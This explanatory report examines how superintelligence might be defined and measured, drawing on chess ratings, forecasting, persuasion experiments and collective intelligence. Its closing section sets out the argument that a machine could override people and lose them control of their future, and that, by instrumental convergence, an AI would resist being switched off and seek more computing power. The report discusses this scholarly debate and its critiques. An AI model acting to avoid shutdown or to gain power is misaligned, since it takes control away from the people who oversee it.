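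This gives a number where most definitions have only "far" or "much". In chess, that number depends heavily on which rating counts as professional. If we take the professional level to be 2200, as AI Impacts does, the gap to Carlsen's 2882 is 682 points, so a machine would need a rating of 2882 + 2 × 682 = 4246. If we take 2500, the rating required for the grandmaster title, it would need only 3646. The best program of 2020 fell short of both, although the best human would have scored about one point in 50 games against it. Even perfect play might not earn a rating of 4246.

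AI Futures Project uses percentiles rather than raw scores. It estimates where a machine would rank among the relevant people, then converts that percentile into standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. In a profession of 1,000 people, the best is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A machine whose lead over the best person was twice that person's lead over the median would be at 9.3, a level that about one person in 10^20 would reach. Because 10^20 is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived, the project asks the reader to imagine drawing people from an endless supply of parallel Earths. Like a very high IQ score, such a figure is a rank in a hypothetical population.

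The size of the profession matters too. In a profession of a million people, the best person is about 4.8 standard deviations above the median, which would raise the threshold from 9.3 to 14.3. To address this problem, AI Futures Project standardises the population in its definition of ASI. Its "median professional" is the median of everyone who took the SAT admissions exam, if they had all trained for the job.

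The definition still needs a link between standard deviations and what a machine could do. For AI research, the project's model assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the value of a researcher's choices by roughly the same factor, up to a limit. If the best researcher, at 3 standard deviations, chooses experiments worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's, one at 9 would choose experiments worth about 50 times as much. The evidence for a constant factor is a survey of 12 people about differences between human researchers, so it can't show whether the pattern continues beyond the human range.

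The project also uses the human range to estimate how quickly AI will improve at choosing experiments, based on how fast AI has crossed the range on other measures. In its median case, if this skill were the only thing improving, each doubling in the speed of AI research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of its simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. The model measures improvement against effective compute, so a gap that AI crossed quickly because of heavy spending is not treated as small. But good historical records exist mostly for tasks that are easy to score, unlike deciding which experiments are worth running.

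## How much room is there above the best human minds?

Yudkowsky's diagram leaves most of the line to the right of Einstein empty. The brain's physical limits are good reason to think that much faster minds with much larger memories are possible, but how much better they would do than the best people depends on the task. Nothing can beat a person who plays draughts perfectly, while chess programs play far better than any human champion. Weather measurements a thousand times better than today's might extend forecasts by only a week.

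### Limits on the human brain

Energy and childbirth limited the size of the human brain. It runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Natural selection also favoured abilities that helped people raise children, and proving theorems rarely helped with that. We therefore have no reason to expect the best human mathematician to be near the limit of what is possible in mathematics. Engineers can build much bigger machines than evolution could. A data centre that draws 200 megawatts uses as much power as ten million brains.

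In his 2014 book, Bostrom compares the speeds of components in brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, while computer processors can exchange optical signals at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second.

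Signal speed also limits how large a brain can usefully be. If two parts of a mind must exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, each signal has 5 milliseconds to arrive. In that time, a nerve signal covers 60 centimetres and light covers 1,500 kilometres.

These ratios don't mean a computer can think ten million times faster than a person. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others, a computer needs many operations to simulate this, and billions of neurons work at once. In a short 2009 essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the speed advantage of an artificial neuron at a million times. He added that better designs and learning algorithms might matter even more than speed and memory, though they are harder to predict.

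The human brain's limits show that larger and faster minds are possible, but not what the extra size and speed would achieve. A sperm whale's brain weighs more than five times as much as ours, but the extra size has not made whales better at mathematics.

### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with more computing power. The grouping into speed, quantity and quality of thought in the last column is this report's addition.

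| Advantage | How it works | What it mainly gives |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books in seconds | Speed |
| Processing speed | More computing power allows more steps in a row, or more at once | Speed, and better answers where searching helps |
| Memory | A system can keep far more in mind at once, and can already memorise large parts of the internet | Possibly better thinking |
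| Moving between computers | A system can switch to a faster machine or spread over several | Speed |
| Exact copying | A copy includes everything the original has learned, and its owner can pause or restore it | Quantity |
| Shared experience | Copies can exchange records of what they did, or the adjustments that training made to them | Quantity, and faster learning |

Memory is the most likely of the six to improve the quality of thinking. Someone checking a 300-page proof may miss that an assumption on page 12 contradicts a step on page 280, because they never have both in mind at once. They could find the contradiction with notes and patience, but only if they thought to compare those two pages.

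Speed can also improve quality. For example, a chess program that examines more moves in the same time plays better moves. This works for problems that a mind can solve by trying many possibilities and recognising a good one, but it may not work for problems that need a new idea, as with Vinge's speeded-up dog.

Some of the advantages may also have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people think well partly *because* they communicate slowly. Since we can exchange little information, we have to build simplified models of the world and of one another. A machine that can exchange everything may never need such models, and so never learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of our abstractions, but it is unclear whether this is enough. Sharing experience also has limits, because a record of someone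 else's decisions may not show what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, at least if we count groups of AI systems. But they write that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and that nobody can be sure it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

### Draughts and chess

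In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that draughts on an 8 × 8 board is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A person who plays perfectly therefore can't lose, even to a machine with unlimited intelligence. The best human players were already close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the greatest of them, lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995.

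Even here a machine could have a small advantage. Two players who never lose may still differ in how often they beat weaker opponents, because one is better at steering the game into positions where people make mistakes.

Chess has much more room above the best humans. The best program of 2020 was rated 676 points above Carlsen's peak, which fits LeCun's view that people are bad at the game. But chess is probably also a draw with perfect play, and strong programs now draw so often that organisers of computer championships make them start from unbalanced positions. A perfect player that beat the best program in one game out of ten and drew the rest would score 55 per cent, which by the rating formula puts it only 35 points ahead. The gap between the human champion and the best program may be far larger than the gap between that program and perfect play, although a rating based on games between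 strong players doesn't measure how many drawn positions a perfect player would turn into wins against people.

### Can people learn what the machine knows?

A machine may outplay people because it calculates more, or because it has learned something they haven't. People can't copy the extra calculation, but they might be able to learn the knowledge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing only against itself.

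AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that might represent a concept behind one of AlphaZero's plans. They kept a pattern only if a second AI program could learn the concept from examples and the pattern contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They then used chess positions that illustrated each concept as puzzles.

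Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
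| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the training and 24 of 52 after it.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away. The point was to lure the pawn forward, which weakened the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster had chosen to develop the bishop normally, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculations. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players learn which ideas belong in which kinds of position and then overlook exceptions, while AlphaZero never learned those habits.

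The result is encouraging, but the study had only four players. All of them had the training, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle or from an easier second set. The training also didn't always work. For example, one player found AlphaZero's move for a concept before the training but missed it on a later puzzle. And because the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program, the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's strength people could learn.

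Still, if people can learn even part of the knowledge encoded in a superhuman machine, some of the room above today's champions is open to them too.

### Predicting a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's measurement of today's weather is off by a small amount δ. After a time t, the error in the forecast will be about

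δ × e^(λt)

where λ is the rate at which errors grow in that system. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some larger amount, Δ. Setting δ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast is useful:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

If errors grow e-fold (about 2.7 times) each day, their growth rate λ is 1 per day. A forecaster who measures temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 10 degrees then has a forecast horizon of ln(100), or about 4.6 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate extend the horizon by ln(1,000), or about 6.9 days, to about 11.5 days. Each further thousandfold improvement would add only another 6.9 days.

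A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments and models but could not change λ, which is a property of the atmosphere. The real limit may be stricter than the formula suggests. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so there may be a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast, however precise the measurements. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random at about 15 days.

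A superintelligence could sometimes avoid needing a prediction it can't make. Someone who can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year can still predict the average rainfall or build a roof.

### Hard computations and slow experiments

Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that faster thinking barely helps. If a plan involves n yes-or-no choices, there are 2^n possible plans. If a machine can check every plan with 60 choices in a day, a machine a million times faster can check every plan with about 80 choices in the same time.

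This limit applies only to a machine that checks every plan. A better method may skip most of them, and a superintelligence should be good at finding such methods. Mathematicians have proved that for some problems, such as finding the best move in a version of chess on ever larger boards, the time needed must grow exponentially in the hardest cases, whatever the method. For many other problems, this is only conjectured. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations, produced by AI in 2026, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a certain class of logic problems must grow exponentially. If one of these refutations holds up, experts have been overestimating how hard those problems are. In practice, people often need only a good plan, which may be far easier to find than the best one.

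Experiments impose a different limit, since cells divide and patients recover at their own pace. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two for thinking and eight for trials. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need eight years.

A superintelligence could save more time by choosing better experiments. Imagine 1,000 equally likely causes of a disease, only one of them right, and a test that takes a month and answers one yes-or-no question. Checking the causes one at a time would take about 500 months on average, or 42 years. A better scientist would use each test to rule out half of the remaining causes and finish in about ten months. Running all ten tests at once would take one month. But no amount of intelligence can get the answer from far fewer than ten such tests, because each one gives only a yes or no.

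Thinking can also replace some experiments. AlphaFold now predicts protein shapes that biologists once had to work out in the laboratory, although it was trained on decades of laboratory results.

### Persuasion

People might also be near the limit at tasks that involve other people. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, where they also call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that much of the remaining error at such tasks comes from chance, which no forecaster or persuader can remove.

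The best evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages, and rated the policy again. The software randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control conversation about something unrelated. The effects below are in points on that scale, compared with the control.

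| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. This reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points, with each lead measured against the AI in the same experiment, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

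The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Its messages then contained about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the different groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 per cent.

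So the AI was as skilled as some of the best debaters in the world, and its lead came from speed and quantity. This also suggests a limit to how large that lead can get. Tripling the number of claims gained the AI about four points. Even if tripling it again gained another four, the AI would have to fit more than a hundred claims into a conversation of about 14 minutes, and few people would read them all.

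In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers from a professional fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new chance to give about four and a half months later.

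These results refute any general claim that AI can't do much better than trained people at persuasion, at least in short written conversations with strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that their prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is a weak test of that. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The AI's lead might also shrink in spoken conversation, where it couldn't deliver 294 words in a second.

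### Forecasting

*AI is not normal technology* claims that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have been falsified or soon will be. The claim about forecasting is premature.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. In this tournament, hundreds of entrants estimate the chances of events over the next four months, such as whether a virus will spread or how much oil will cost. AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours with about $2,000 worth of data and computing power. But according to the Hindustan Times, the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and with so many of them the winner usually needs some luck.

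Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, has also compared the ten best AI systems with ten of its professional forecasters, combining each team's forecasts into one. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Period | AI team's score | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | No |
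| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Yes |

The spring comparison covered 99 questions, and its margin of error runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every AI system in the spring, but only four did by the summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistics to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

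Some of those questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects the odds. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would have done better than most of them, so a good score on those questions is weak evidence of insight.

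AI has therefore caught up with very good human forecasters without clearly passing them. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close. This evidence is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but a tie doesn't show that there is a ceiling, because a machine that is improving quickly would also tie with people before passing them.

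Betting results might show that there is some room above the best human minds, since a forecaster who reliably beats the market must know something that the price doesn't reflect. The Hindustan Times reports that one AI forecasting firm made 6 per cent on $100,000 over about three months, and that a developer at another turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second return is the sixth-best in the history of the Kalshi exchange, but it could be luck, because with so many gamblers a few will do extremely well by chance.

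Older evidence also indicates that skill matters. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. If errors about world affairs grew by a factor of e each day, as in the weather example, forecasting 240 days further ahead would require information about 10^104 times more accurate. Human affairs must therefore be more predictable over months than that rate of error growth implies, and machines may have room to look further ahead than superforecasters do.

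Even if AI forecasts are no more accurate than human ones, they are much cheaper and faster. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Developers can also erase an AI's memory of an event, have it forecast the same event again with different instructions, and see which changes help.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that people are still better than AI at predicting events years ahead. No one has been able to test this properly, because good AI forecasters are too new and a five-year forecast takes five years to score.

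## Should the comparison be with one mind or with humanity as a whole?

Most definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with the best individual, whereas Metaculus compared a team of AI systems with a team of people. The best individual is a low bar if human achievement comes mainly from groups and from knowledge built up over generations. A large group would be a higher bar, but it is hard to say exactly what a group can do.

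### The collective brain

François Chollet raised this objection in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) quotes much of it. In the quoted passages, Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes tools, books and other people. A smart person who grows up in the jungle, he writes, is "but a hairless ape". He adds that if brains were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would gain exceptional power over the world, and they don't.

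Good's argument compares the machine with one designer at a time, which is a problem because no single person will have designed the first such machine. Chollet expects civilisation as a whole to build it, and says the machine will be no more able than any one of us to build something superior to itself. By Bostrom's 1998 figure, it took 400 engineers to produce a chip. A machine that did as much work as three of them would be better than every engineer on the team, but adding it would increase the team's work by less than 1 per cent.

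Joseph Henrich of Harvard and Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics have made the fullest case that groups make people clever. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that an invention doesn't require a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on one particular neuron. They attribute new ideas to luck, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas, and conclude that a society that connects more people will have more of them.

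As evidence, Henrich and Muthukrishna point out in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) that more than one person independently came up with each of calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. This shows that no single inventor was indispensable, but ability could still have mattered, since Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus, were exceptionally able.

Their laboratory evidence is more direct. In one set of experiments, volunteers learned to tie rock-climbing knots or copy a complicated picture with image-editing software, and later volunteers learned from them. Some learners had more teachers than others. By the final generation, the worst performer among those with more teachers was better than the best performer among those with fewer, although both groups had started with some naturally gifted people.

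There is similar evidence from history. Patents per person in American counties doubled in the twenty years after the railway arrived. After the immigration law of 1924, which Brigham's ranking of races had helped bring about, patenting fell by two-thirds in the 36 fields where Eastern Europeans had contributed. Native-born Americans also patented 62 per cent less. The Depression began five years later, so estimates of the law's effect depend on how well researchers allowed for other changes.

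Individual ability still matters. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people build virtual objects on a computer. Groups built more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time, but people's own reasoning also played an important part.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, go further than Chollet. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), they call any comparison of AI with human intelligence a "category error", because human intelligence is social and embodied while AI systems process information in isolation. They also note that about 80 per cent of online content is in ten languages, so AI learns from only a small part of humanity.

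Their essay gives good reason to make the comparison harder, but not to give it up. We can ask whether a machine designs better vaccines than a laboratory does, even though the laboratory is a social institution and the machine isn't. The claim about isolation is also doubtful. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent achievements includes groups of AI agents that hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. A language model also learns from what millions of people wrote, so it starts with more of humanity's written knowledge than any person could read. It lacks the know-how that nobody writes down, which Henrich and Muthukrishna say people can pick up only by working alongside experts.

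### Can one mind beat many?

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet gives two cases of a single mind beating a crowd. In the first, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently because speech carries so little information between them, and that a machine wouldn't need a thousand times one person's brainpower to outdo a thousand people.

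One game is weak evidence, and chess favours individuals over teams. A team has to agree on every move, and the opinions of many weak players don't add up to one deep calculation. Designing an airliner is different, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the engines. Kasparov had also spent his life studying other people's games, so he was using the collective brain too.

The second case is about accumulated knowledge. Human Go players built up their understanding of the game over many generations. AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017, surpassed that understanding in three days, learning only by playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general machine couldn't do the same with scientific method.

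The rules of Go are complete and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can replay something like the whole history of Go in a few days. Nobody can write down the rules of the human body that precisely, so a program can't replay the history of medicine. A machine can do without humanity's accumulated knowledge where it has a good simulator, but elsewhere it has to learn from people or run its own experiments.

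### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Both of Bostrom's 1998 reasons for excluding companies are weaker than they look. He said companies are not intellects, but his definition allows a superintelligence to be a network of computers, so being made of parts can't disqualify a company. He also said they do worse than one person at some tasks, but that happens only if a group insists on acting as a group. Genewein and colleagues let their imaginary team of experts hand a task to its best member whenever that works better, so the team never does worse than that person.

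By 2014 Bostrom had made room for groups. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of his book, summarises the three forms he distinguished:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a person can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that work together. Adding more of them or organising them better improves it.
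- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, even if it is no faster than they are at the work they can do.

Bostrom's speed and quality superintelligence resemble Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity, respectively. Collective superintelligence answers Chollet's point that groups achieve more than individuals, because machines can form groups too. Under the definition in Bostrom's book, a collective superintelligence must also vastly outperform any existing system, so today's companies and universities don't qualify, even if they think.

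Each form suits different work. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, someone who thinks and types ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once will be only somewhat quicker than one. A collective needs work it can divide and loses time to communication. Bostrom thought the differences might not last, since any of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

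Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, combined intelligence, numbers and speed in 2024 when he described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He meant millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He still used the best human mind as the unit, but multiplied it. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years of expert work every year. Yet Amodei predicted only that biology might make fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten years. Even in this optimistic forecast, progress speeds up only about tenfold, so the amount of thinking is a poor guide to it.

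### Two hundred thousand years of work in one

Genewein and colleagues' test compares an ASI with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If there are 20,000 experts, about as many as in a specialised research field or a large corporation, they do 200,000 person-years of work. The ASI should be about ten times faster, so it has one year to do better.

Matching this in quantity alone would take 200,000 copies of a machine that works like one expert, or 20,000 copies that each work ten times as fast. Copying a program is easy, and Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, were collectively superintelligent. On this view, a machine could pass the test even if no single copy were cleverer than the best human.

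But the same quantity of work doesn't guarantee the same result, because some steps have to wait for others. If the group spends a fraction *s* of its ten years on steps that nothing can shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, a machine that does everything else instantly is only 1/*s* times as fast as the group. It can reach the required factor of ten only if at most a tenth of the time is fixed, and if a fifth is fixed, it needs at least two years, however many copies it runs.

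Yudkowsky allows for this kind of bottleneck in his own estimate. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only today's computers for their experiments, progress might be 50 times faster. The speedup would fall that far short of a thousand if just under 2 per cent of the work stayed at its old speed.

Coordination causes other losses. Among 20,000 people there are about 200 million pairs, so they can't all keep one another informed. Human organisations deal with this by adding layers of managers, but each layer loses some of what the layer below knows. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups might need fewer layers, because a machine in charge could in effect talk to every worker directly. They leave open whether such a group's ability would grow in proportion to its size.

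Copies of one program are also more alike than people are. If five experts are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them will be right about 84 per cent of the time. Five copies of a program that is right 70 per cent of the time, all making the same mistakes, will still be right 70 per cent of the time. Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown how far a group of similar language models can become more than the sum of its parts.

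Sharing everything can make this worse. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. After Henry Ford introduced the cheaper, longer-range Model T in 1908, electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century. When everyone can see the best current solution, few people persist with an alternative that is worse at first but might eventually be better. In experiments, populations split into partly separate groups can do better than fully connected ones. A million AI copies that instantly share what they learn might therefore need to be kept partly separate.

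Each extra mind may also add less as a group grows. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites research in which a culture's complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of its population. If scientific progress followed the same pattern, going from 20,000 experts to 200,000 would add only as much as going from 2,000 to 20,000. The pattern isn't universal, since music and language don't clearly change faster in larger populations. How a population is connected may matter more than its size.

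Economists also find that innovation hasn't kept pace with the growing number of scientists, but they disagree about why, and so did the readers who discussed the guide to Bostrom's chapter. One blamed poor organisation, because scientists can't read most of what other scientists publish. Another, who had worked on graphene, said that the simple experiments had been done and that each new one was much harder than the last. A well-organised group of machines could make up much of the shortfall if the first reader is right, but would face the same harder problems as everyone else if the second is.

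### Do groups have a general intelligence of their own?

Groups would be easier to use as a standard of comparison if some were more capable than others at everything. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues tested for this by giving varied tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, similar to general intelligence (g) in individuals, accounted for about 43 per cent of the differences between groups. This factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. Groups scored higher on it if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking.

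Other researchers have challenged both findings. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people and found that individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking made no difference.

A 2021 meta-analysis of 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, again found a general factor and concluded that how a group works together matters more than how able its members are. Woolley co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent check. Henrich and Muthukrishna agree with her, but they describe the link with individual IQ as moderate and cite a study in which social skills affected a team's performance as much as IQ did.

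Even if the factor is real, it is little help in defining superintelligence. Like g, it describes differences within the sample, here very small groups doing short tasks. It doesn't measure how far a laboratory is ahead of an individual, or show whether the best company at designing chips would also be the best at running a hospital. A machine that surpassed one kind of organisation might not surpass the others, so a test like Genewein and colleagues' has to compare it with a suitable team for each task.

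### When people have better tools

Human performance also changes over time. Yudkowsky points out that someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner couldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People's brains have hardly changed since. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) therefore distinguishes "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with tools. A machine with more intelligence than people may still have less techne.

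AI is itself one of those tools, which complicates any comparison with people as they are at the time. Suppose people score 60 on some test and a machine scores 80. People who can use the machine could submit its answers and score 80 too, and if they catch some of its mistakes they might score 90. A better machine might score 95, but then people who use it well will also score at least 95. At best, a machine can match people who have the same machine and know when to trust it.

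This is why Genewein and colleagues limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. But this limit makes the test less realistic as technology improves. A laboratory in 2026 has AI tools that the imaginary experts lack, so a future machine could pass the test and still be less of an advance on real laboratories than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

Another proposed test, the "human obsolescence" definition, has no fixed date. It counts a system as an ASI if the system performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. A machine that scores 80 alone but 90 with people's help fails this test, because people can still improve its results.

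Genewein and colleagues set this definition aside for two reasons. It could be far harder to meet, because people who use AI might keep adding something useful long after the AI had surpassed every unaided group. It also encourages the mistake of thinking that people would no longer be needed. A client who can't improve an architect's plans, for example, still has to say what kind of house they want.

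Another weakness of the definition is that it doesn't measure how far ahead a machine is. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly already meets the definition for that game, since 20,000 experts couldn't improve its play, but a child can play just as well.

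## Does the case for catastrophic risk depend on this picture?

The best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe starts from a machine that far surpasses people at almost everything. The argument works nearly as well if the machine surpasses people only in the abilities that bring power, such as hacking and persuasion. Some dangers require superhuman ability in only one field or don't require it at all.

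### The argument, and what "intelligent" means in it

The argument comes mainly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and goes roughly like this:

1. People will probably build a machine far more intelligent than they are.
2. A machine that intelligent would have the means to override them.
3. Its goals need not match theirs, because a machine can be highly intelligent whatever it wants.
4. So people could lose control of their future, and might not survive.

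Bostrom calls the reason given in step 3 the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* explains why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might still come into conflict with people. Whether its goal is to prove theorems or count grains of sand, more computing power will help it and being switched off will hinder it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes the orthogonality thesis as the cornerstone of Bostrom's argument, and notes that both he and Russell defend a version of instrumental convergence.

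The word "intelligent" means something different in each of the first three steps. In step 1 it usually means better than people at virtually everything, as in the standard definitions. Step 2 needs only the abilities that would let a machine get its way against opposition. In step 3, intelligence is skill at reaching a goal, whatever the goal is, and AlphaGo has plenty of that skill without having power over anyone.

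If a term changes meaning during an argument, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, banks lend money and every river has two banks, but that doesn't mean every river has two lenders, because "bank" has a different meaning in each premise.

### Does breadth bring better goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this charge. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true in a different sense of "intelligence". The first requires *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The second requires *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching goals one already has.

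They then try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend a life. A machine that surpassed people in virtually every domain should also be able to question its goals.

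If it is instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful. AlphaGo doesn't threaten anyone, because it represents nothing beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to think beyond the game in this way could also reflect on its goal and notice that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why its reflection should stop before that point.

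Fodor had made a similar complaint in his 2018 critique of Bostrom. He argued that a machine good only at prediction and planning might never learn to manipulate people or do science, so it might not gain the powers Bostrom expects. A machine that could do everything people do would also write poetry, weigh moral dilemmas and examine its own motives. Fodor thought it extraordinarily unlikely that such a machine would keep believing it had reason to pursue only paperclips.

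The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he says he can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so the instrumental sense is enough for the whole argument. Müller himself uses the word this way in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where he describes intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour that helps to reach goals.

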